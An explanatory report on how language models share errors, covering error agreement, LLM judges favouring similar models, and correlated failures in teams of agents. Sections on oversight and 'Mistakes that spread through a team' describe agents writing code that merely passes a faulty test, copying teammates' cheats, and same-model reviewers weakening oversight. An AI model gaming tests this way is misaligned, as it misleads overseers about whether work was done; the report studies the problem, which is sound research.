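Error agreement is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every model in a pool gets wrong. The two measures can give opposite impressions of the same models. Suppose two pairs of models answer questions with four options, and every model is wrong on 20 per cent of them. In the first pair, both models fail on the same questions but each picks a wrong option at random, so the all-wrong rate is 20 per cent and error agreement is about 33 per cent. In the second pair, the models fail independently, but each question has one wrong option that both choose whenever they fail, so the all-wrong rate is 4 per cent and error agreement is 100 per cent.

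| | Same questions, random wrong options | Independent failures, same wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 20% | 4% |
| Error agreement | 0.33 | 1 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 6.7% | 4% |

Error agreement does not measure how often both models are wrong, so the pair that fails together only as often as chance predicts can still have the highest error agreement. The all-wrong rate (the top row, for two models) does not measure whether the wrong answers match, which determines whether a voter would detect a disagreement. In a large pool, it also excludes questions that only one model gets right, although a majority vote would fail on them.

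### Agreement between developers' models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated error agreement from the answers published by two leaderboards, which rank models by test score. One, run by the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, used 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford University's Helm, used 14,042 questions with four options each.

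| Leaderboard | Models | Error agreement | If wrong answers were random | Pairs above the random level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 0.42 | 0.127 | 100% |
| Helm | 71 | 0.60 | 0.333 | 97.5% |

They then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to its error agreement when the others stay the same. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 0.066 and sharing a base architecture added 0.076. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 0.022, and accuracy mattered much more. For two Helm models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts an error agreement of about 0.74, compared with 0.60 for two average models. An engineer who picks the best model from each of several companies will therefore tend to get models whose mistakes are unusually alike.

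The regression explained 34 per cent of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61 per cent on Helm, so an engineer cannot rely on these characteristics to predict how alike two particular models are. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. A voter that used both would in effect count one model twice. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two are related.

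Models also make similar errors outside exams. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of the correlation comes from the events rather than the models. Two forecasters who both give an event an 80 per cent chance make the same error if it does not happen, even if they have nothing else in common.

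In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had 20 firms rank the same applicants with models drawn from a pool of 20, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings had been random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the models' agreement on them may have been correct.

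### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that also depends on whether two models fail on the same questions. Their score, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The observed agreement on a question is the sum, over all options, of the product of the two models' probabilities for that option. The chance agreement is what two independent models would reach if each gave the correct option the same average probability as its real counterpart and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. If the models in the two invented pairs put all their probability on the option they choose, the pair that fails on the same questions scores 0.62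 and the pair that fails independently scores 0.08.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two collections of difficult questions, the more accurate models were more similar to each other. Goel and colleagues consider this a danger for AI oversight, in which models check or train other models. As models improve, people find their mistakes harder to spot and rely more on other models to catch them, but those models increasingly make the same mistakes.

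The trend may not be limited to AI. Among the human-written programs van der Meulen took from the Online Judge, the failures of the reliable programs were also further from independent than those of the unreliable ones.

### Models that mark other models' answers

Developers often save money by having one model, called the judge, mark the answers of another. If the judge accepts an answer whenever it would have given the same one, the other model's score is wrong by

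judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

Suppose the judge is right on 80 per cent of questions and the model it marks is right on 60 per cent. The model is right on 5 per cent of questions where the judge is wrong, and both are wrong on 15 per cent. If they choose the same wrong option on 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, the judge wrongly accepts 9 per cent of the answers and wrongly rejects 5 per cent, so the model scores 64 per cent. If they chose wrong options at random, the wrong acceptances and rejections would cancel out and the model would score 60 per cent.

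Kim and colleagues found that every model they used as a judge on the HELM benchmark overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. The judges underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot give credit for a correct answer to a question that it gets wrong itself.

Choosing a judge from another company does not solve the problem if its mistakes are similar to those of the model it marks. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers using only their own knowledge. All nine favoured models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice questions, by 51 per cent to 41.

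### Questions that defeat every model

If every model in a pool gets a question wrong, a system that returns one of their answers must get it wrong too. This applies to majority votes and to routers, which pick one model for each question. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the accuracy of such a system cannot exceed one minus the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that reads the models' answers and then writes a new one could exceed this limit.

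Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems from the MATH-500 collection, an all-wrong rate of 0.052. The best single model solved 83.6 per cent of the problems. A perfect router, which sends each problem to a model that can solve it if there is one, would have solved 94.8 per cent.

The correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all 67 are wrong, just as pairwise independence did not determine how often A, B and C all failed. Chen fitted a Gaussian copula with a separate correlation for every pair, and it predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.023, or about eight problems instead of the actual 17. A simpler version with one shared correlation was accurate for two models, but the true rate for all 67 was about 2.5 times its prediction.

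Chen's explanation, which resembles the beta-factor model, is that all the language models fail on the same few questions and fail more or less independently on the rest. The fitted copula does not include questions that all the models fail, so its predicted rate of simultaneous failure keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows.

The other tests gave these results:

| Test | Models | Questions all got wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
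|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 0.052 | 0.030 to 0.081 |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 0.044 | 0.023 to 0.073 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 0.079 | 0.026 to 0.176 |
| Graduate-level science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 0.127 | 0.062 to 0.220 |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0 | 0 to 0.03 |

A low all-wrong rate means that at least one model usually answers correctly, but a real system may not be able to pick that model. In a pool of 15 models, the best one scored 92.3 per cent on a mixture of tests. Perfect routing, which sends each question to a model that answers it correctly if there is one, would have scored 96.7. Chen trained a router that gained about 9 per cent of the difference, too little to distinguish from zero. GPT-5-mini, used as a router and given a description of each model's strengths, chose the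 best overall model for every question. On a harder test, votes among three of the 15 models scored on average 10 percentage points lower than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it.

Voting across different models helped when the models were about equally good. Votes among three different models from a closely matched group beat votes among three answers from the single best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more strongly correlated, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

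### Predicting shared failure from how models write

Counting shared failures requires questions with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a clue in ordinary writing instead. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and used a file-compression program to compare them. Compression shortens a text by exploiting patterns that recur, so two texts with the same habits of phrasing take up less space together than two unrelated ones. The distance between texts x and y is

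(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed length and xy is one text followed by the other. If each compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together to 1,600, the distance is 0.6.

Two texts can also differ because one uses more punctuation or unusual characters. Tieman and Markou therefore repeated the measurement with the bytes of each reply shuffled, and removed the part of the distance that the shuffled versions explained. They compared the remaining distance with how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests.

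Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared slightly fewer failures. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.309 to −0.122. This accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in how the pairs rank. The correlation was negative on all ten tests, but the interval included zero on six of them. Without the correction for characters, pairs that wrote more differently shared slightly more failures.

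This is too weak to replace a direct count of shared failures. It might help an engineer shortlist models when no suitable test exists, but Tieman and Markou did not check whether a group of models chosen this way votes more reliably.

### Faults in the tests

Some of the apparent similarity between models comes from flaws in the test. If the official answer to a question is wrong, all the models that give the right answer are marked wrong and appear to share a mistake. Suppose this happens on 2 per cent of questions. Two mediocre models are both marked wrong on 30 per cent of questions, and they give the same answer on all the mislabelled ones and half of the other 28 per cent. Their error agreement is 16/30, or 0.53. Two better models are both marked wrong on 6 per cent, and they give the same answer on all the mislabelled ones and half of the other 4 per cent. Their error agreement is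 4/6, or 0.67. The better models have higher error agreement, although their real mistakes are no more alike. Ambiguous questions can have the same effect if good models all choose a reading that the examiner did not intend.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) confirms that older tests contain wrong labels and ambiguous questions. Even after careful cleaning, leading models still failed some questions, and they consistently failed certain kinds. Flawed questions therefore cannot explain every shared error, but they could explain many of the rare ones that most affect the all-wrong rate. Chen does not report checking the official answers to the 17 mathematics problems. For the programming test, Chen kept only problems for which a known correct program passed the grader, so flawed questions are a less likely explanation for its five all-wrong problems.

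Tempting wrong options are harder to rule out as an explanation for shared errors. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 189 models answered 31,554 multiple-choice questions. It found that wrong options differ in their appeal, and that each option's appeal changes with a model's ability. On one question whose answer was the Sun, models with partial knowledge were drawn to Saturn. If three quarters of wrong answers to a four-option question go to one option and the rest divide evenly, two unrelated models will have an error agreement of 0.59. This is almost exactly the Helm average, so agreement above the level expected from random choice is weak evidence that models have anything in common beyond finding the same options plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that better models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the truth.

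To allow for tempting wrong answers, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each one attracts models in general. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than this estimate predicted, even pairs whose writing differed most. But the calculation assumes that a pair's failures are equally likely on every question. Because some questions are harder than others, even two unrelated models would exceed this baseline, as in the Eckhardt-Lee model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 and two Claude models picked the same wrong options more often than their separate answering habits predict. The test was small and exploratory, and Ding could not tell whether shared training or flawed questions caused the overlap.

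Some language models favour a particular letter when answering multiple-choice questions. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 500 questions to 24 small models four times, moving the options to different letters each time. Apart from the effect of general ability, the strongest pattern in the models' shared correct answers followed the letter of the correct option, not the content of the question. Much of this pattern came from one model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 per cent of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions, the remaining pattern was marginal and largely due to two pairs of near-identical models.

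The format also affects the all-wrong rate. Chen found no graduate-level science question that every model missed in multiple-choice form, but ten out of 79 in free-response form. Guessing explains part of the difference. If ten models guess at random among four options, the chance that all ten miss is only 6 per cent, so a large pool can have an all-wrong rate near zero even if its models have little knowledge of the subject. The multiple-choice pool was also larger, which lowers the rate further. Five judge models graded the free responses, and the all-wrong rate of 0.127 falls to 0.038 if one judge's approval is enough and rises to 0.241 if all five must approve.

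Finally, the models in the two largest comparisons, by Kim and colleagues and by Goel and colleagues, date from early 2025 or earlier, and many were small. Both comparisons link accuracy to similarity across models that existed at one time, but neither followed models as they improved. The 2026 studies found shared errors among much newer models, but Chen left out versions designed for long reasoning. Chen also lists MATH-500 among the tests that models have nearly solved, yet the best of the 67 models scored only 83.6 per cent on it. Adding stronger reasoning models might well shorten the list of 17 problems that every model got wrong.

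### Why models share errors

Overlapping training data is the most obvious explanation of shared errors, since every large developer collects text from the web, and a misconception common there can enter all their models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares what four families of models reported about 300 writing systems. All four departed from the expected figures in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts. The paper attributes this to shared web text because the companies and training methods differ. But the families may have other things in common, and a mistake in the expected figures would also make all four appear to share a bias.

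A model can also pick up mistakes through distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. In a similar experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on smaller models' labels for tasks with two possible answers. They also trained the same larger models on correct labels, which shows what each could have learned. They then looked at new questions that a larger model got right after training on correct labels. On these questions, the version trained on the smaller model's labels failed about 3 per cent of the time when the smaller model was right, and 28 per cent when the smaller model was wrong. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer, because there were only two options. Some of the difference may be due to difficulty, because a small model tends to fail on harder questions, but the gap is large. Distillation or a common origin could explain the near-identical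 models from Google and Writer, though there is no public evidence of either.

After a model has learned from general text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models with this extra training than among models without it. They suggest this is because developers use similar collections of instructions. They also studied models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual network design, and concluded that changing the design may not be enough to make models diverse.

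Even unrelated models fail together because some questions are harder than others. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain why better models are more alike. Difficulty could still account for much of the similarity between models at any given level of ability.

Language models from different companies sometimes make the same errors because they all receive the same poor evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama on determining how bets on real events had turned out. Each was right about 82 per cent of the time, and a vote among them was less accurate than the 91 per cent expected if their errors were independent. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 per cent of the time, usually because the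 retrieved evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

None of these studies varied one cause while holding the others fixed. Doing so would require, for example, equally capable models that differ only in their training text. Goel and colleagues say that making a model less similar to others without making it worse is an open problem.

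## Teams of AI agents built on one model

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into three parts: the model, which plans; the harness, which turns the model's output into actions and reports the results to it; and the scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. Many products run several agents on one base model. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on one task in parallel, and Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of Claude.

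If models from different companies make similar mistakes, agents built on the same model should do so even more often. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns operators that these shared mistakes are hard to notice, because agents that all give the same wrong answer look just like agents that agree on the right one.

### What the agents share

Agents on one base model share the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they also share training data and later training in following instructions. They often share prompts, tools and sources as well. Their answers to the same prompt can still differ because of sampling, in which the model picks each word partly at random. An operator can also assign the agents different roles, such as writer and critic, and each agent's context, the text it has read so far, may be different.

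When the agents differ only in sampling, the Eckhardt-Lee model fits almost exactly, with θ(x) as the share of runs that get question x wrong. θ(x) is easy to measure for a language model, unlike for human programmers, because anyone who knows the right answer can ask the question a hundred times and count the wrong answers.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from one model. As the number of samples grows, a vote among them converges on the answer the model gives most often, so if that answer is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to be wrong.

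A fault in the base model counts toward the fault threshold as a fault in every agent that uses it. If two agents in a team of three share a model, a fault in that model can produce a wrong majority. A team with a reliable voter needs three models to tolerate a fault in any one of them, and a Byzantine protocol needs four. Agents on one model can still outvote a member that fails independently, such as through a broken connection or an unlucky sample. Shared tools and sources count the same way, so four different models that all rely on one falsified web page give no protection against it.

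### Replacing one of two identical agents

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much it helps to use different models in a team of agents. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the results. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code scored the results, so they didn't depend on a language model's judgement. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The second ran the same model on 6,000 tasks, a smaller model from the same company on another 6,000, and a Google model on the remaining 6,000.

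| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail, if independent | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (same model) | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 6.66 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 4.88 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 4.67 |

Changing the second agent's model cut the odds ratio from about 780 to 131 with Ministral and 107 with Gemma, which still indicates very strong dependence. When the first agent failed, a second copy of Mistral Small succeeded 8 per cent of the time, Gemma 13 per cent and Ministral 3 per cent. Ministral's failures were less closely tied to the first agent's, but it failed so often that it was a worse backup than another copy of Mistral Small.

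Switching to a different company's model had no clear effect beyond that of switching to a different model. The log odds ratios for Ministral and Gemma differ by 0.21, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.09 to 0.55. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted a reduction and report that the prediction failed. They tried only one model of each kind, so the result is weak evidence about vendors in general. Kim and colleagues, who compared hundreds of models, did find slightly higher error agreement between models from the same developer.

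In one layout, three agents worked separately. The researchers changed one agent's model and left the other two on Mistral Small. The dependence between those two stayed the same throughout, which suggests that the new model, rather than some other difference between the runs, caused the changes elsewhere.

The strength of the dependence may be specific to this set-up. The models were small and failed on more than a third of the tasks, and all the tasks came from just six generators. A low temperature setting also made repeated runs more alike. The replacement models differed from Mistral Small in both ability and the kinds of mistakes they made, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

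The choice of measure also affects which partner looks more dependent. Of the tasks on which at least one agent failed, both failed on 74 per cent with Ministral and 79 per cent with Gemma. Gemma's figure is higher only because Ministral failed alone so often.

In a smaller run, the much stronger Grok 4.5 went first and failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks. Mistral Small went second and failed on all of those 33. Mistral Small failed on 6 per cent of tasks overall, compared with 37 per cent in the main experiment, apparently because it had better work to build on. Improving the first agent in a chain may therefore help more than making the second one different.

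### Ten forecasters worth 1.4

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied larger teams in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, traders buy shares in possible outcomes, and the price serves as the group's forecast. Ten agents running Llama 3.1 8B traded on questions with two possible answers from a test built around common misconceptions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.70, so by the usual formula the ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

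The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 per cent as the number of agents rose from five to 40. Copying cannot explain most of the correlation. Each trader could see the current price and might have followed the others, but separate runs of the same model, with no market, still had a correlation of 0.59.

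Across four families of models, the average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At these averages, ten agents that each ran on a different model would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. If five agents ran on each of two models, 20 of the 45 pairs would share a model, and the team would be equivalent to only about 1.8.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training. In the method they studied, developers collect pairs of answers, mark the better one, and train the model to make it more likely. The researchers compared models from just before and just after this step:

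| Model | Error correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The comparison is good evidence that preference training raises the correlation, since the earlier and later models differ only in that step. The Princeton figures are the weakest, because a model that scores 54 per cent on questions with two possible answers is mostly guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated.

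A higher correlation does not necessarily make a team worse. Suppose one model has a 30 per cent chance of getting each question wrong on any run, independently of its other runs. A vote among many runs would nearly always be right. Another model always gets the same 70 per cent of questions right and the rest wrong. It has the same accuracy, but its errors are perfectly correlated, so voting does not help. Preference training seems to move models towards the second pattern. It also made single answers from the larger Tulu model 10 percentage points more accurate, so each answer may already include some of the improvement a vote might have brought.

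### When a stronger agent is the better purchase

Ten agents cost about ten times as much to run as one, so the fair comparison is with a single agent that has ten times the resources, for example more time to reason or more use of tools. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, analyse this choice mathematically. If each agent estimates a quantity with average squared error v, and their errors have correlation ρ, the error of the team's average is v divided by the number of independent agents the team is worth. However large the team becomes, the error cannot fall below ρv. With v set at 100, the team's error is:

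| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 33 | 60 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | 46 | 73 |
| 100 | 1 | 41 | 70 |

At the correlation of the ten Llama traders, three agents achieve two thirds of the improvement possible with any number of agents. The same money could instead be spent on one agent, whose error Liu and colleagues assume to fall in proportion to x^(−β), where x is its resources and β measures how well it uses them. If β is 0.5, ten times the resources reduce the single agent's error from 100 to 32, which is lower than the error of ten agents at either positive correlation in the table. If β is 0.2, the error falls only to 63, which is lower than the team's error at ρ = 0.7 but higher than its error at ρ = 0.4. These figures leave out the cost of messages between agents, which would favour the single agent further.

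Large teams also need layers of coordinators, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Correlation makes these layers fragile. Liu and colleagues consider agents that answer yes-or-no questions slightly better than chance and report in groups of three to coordinators, who take the majority and report upwards in the same way. Each layer multiplies the agents' small advantage over chance by

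(1 − 2ε) × (ρ + 1.5(1 − ρ)),

where ε is the probability that a coordinator receives a vote wrongly. If the product is 1 or less, adding layers brings the final decision closer to a coin toss. Independent agents can tolerate errors in almost one message in six. With ρ = 0.7, the limit is about one in 15.

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions only in simulations, and they assumed the same correlation at every layer, which probably makes teams built on a single model look better than they are. Averaging within a group reduces the agents' individual errors but leaves the shared ones, so the groups' reports are more alike than the individual agents' reports. If any two agents have a correlation of 0.7, the averages of separate groups of three have a correlation of 0.875.

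### Mistakes that spread through a team

Agents that read each other's work can fail together even if they would not have done so separately. Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, that help distinguish failures that spread this way from failures with a shared cause. In the main task, agents solved programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code that merely satisfied the test, and to report any task they could not complete. Vaid counted code that merely satisfied the test as cheating.

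Agents on the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any agent could see another's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it, so the sentence was a common cause of the cheating.

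Cheating also spread in later rounds. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. To confirm that the record itself made the difference, Vaid planted the same cheat in some records and changed only its label or the surrounding text. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem in the same networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

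A reviewer on the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated anyway. Deleting rejected work might help, though Vaid did not test that. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record contained one cheater's unlabelled code, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

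Changing the model had the largest effect. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Including some agents that report the fault in a team would presumably slow the spread of cheating, but the experiment tested each model separately.

Outside experiments, the two explanations are harder to separate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents used a message board to share ways to cheat, but they had probably been looking for ways to cheat before they found the board.

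Discussion can also remove almost all of a team's independence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had three agents debate questions for twelve rounds. By the end, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each agent reconsidered its answer alone. The debate improved accuracy only slightly over a vote on the initial answers. An operator who wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore record the votes before the agents talk.

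### Remedies

Changing the prompts is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Begin and colleagues gave ten Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic and domain expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The market's accuracy rose from 70 to 73 per cent, but this could be due to chance. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, changing the kind of prompt had almost no effect on the gain from voting. Raising the temperature is less promising. At the highest setting that Begin and colleagues tried, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from about 70 to 62 per cent. The agents kept their shared misconceptions and made additional random mistakes.

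The evidence for using different models is stronger, but the benefit is limited. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that panels of models from several providers levelled off at about two to three effective votes, with little gain after the fifth judge. The choice of models matters more than their number. In *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026), teams selected for both individual quality and low overlap in errors did better than teams selected for quality alone.

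Mixed teams can also gain for a reason unrelated to redundancy. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) paired one model that plans with another that carries out the plan. On a software engineering test, one pair scored 44 points higher than single-model teams would have at the same cost, but with the roles reversed it scored 8 points lower than they would have. The gain comes from giving each model the job it does best, and the task still fails if either model fails.

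Giving agents different information addresses mistakes that changing the model cannot remove. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, for example, poor evidence misled three different models. Agents that search separate sources might avoid such mistakes, much as a reactor's pressure sensor can reveal an accident that its temperature sensor misses. Support for this remedy comes more from that reasoning than from experiments with agents, and separate searches may still lead to the same misleading article.

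Checkers that are not language models, such as compilers, test suites and proof checkers, share no training data with the agents. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that they restore independence only for the kinds of fault they cover. A proof checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. Such checkers can also be wrong. In Vaid's experiments, an ordinary automated test accepted cheats that other agents then copied.

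Ghanem also proposes measuring a checker's independence from the agent it checks by comparing how often it misses the agent's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from another source. If a reviewer misses 40 per cent of the agent's mistakes and 10 per cent of the others, the ratio is 4, and calculations that assume independence underestimate the number of mistakes that get through by a factor of 4. The measure also applies to human reviewers, who may no longer be independent if they read the model's verdict before forming an opinion.

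### The case for one excellent model

A group of weaker models can be worse than one good model even if they fail independently. Suppose the best model is wrong on 5 per cent of tasks. Three models that independently fail on 20 per cent of tasks each will produce a wrong majority on 10.4 per cent. To match the best model, each would have to be wrong on no more than about 13.5 per cent. That limit drops to about 9 per cent if their failures have a correlation of 0.4, as Begin and colleagues found between the models they tested, and follow the pattern that Liu and colleagues assume.

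*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. But models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, so wrong answers could outvote the right one. However, on a test of formal logic, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that teams of different models beat teams of the same size built on the best single model, even when the single-model teams used varied prompts.

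The way a system produces its final answer explains part of the disagreement over whether mixing models helps. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) describes two earlier studies of systems in which a model merges several answers into one. One found that mixing models improved the result, and the other found that merging several answers from the best model worked better. In the paper's own experiments, a judge that picked one answer beat merging on all 42 tasks, and the merged answers lost to a single model more than 80 per cent of the time. A weak but unusual model can help a good judge because it sometimes supplies the only correct answer, but it mostly adds mistakes if the system merges or averages all the answers.

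A second, weaker model may still be useful for detecting the best model's mistakes. If the best model is wrong on 5 per cent of tasks and the weaker one is independently wrong on 20 per cent, both are wrong on only 1 per cent, so disagreements would reveal at least four fifths of the best model's mistakes. The models would also disagree on the 19 per cent of tasks where only the weaker one is wrong, and these would be false alarms. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the cost of having a person review the disagreements and on how much harm an undetected mistake can do.
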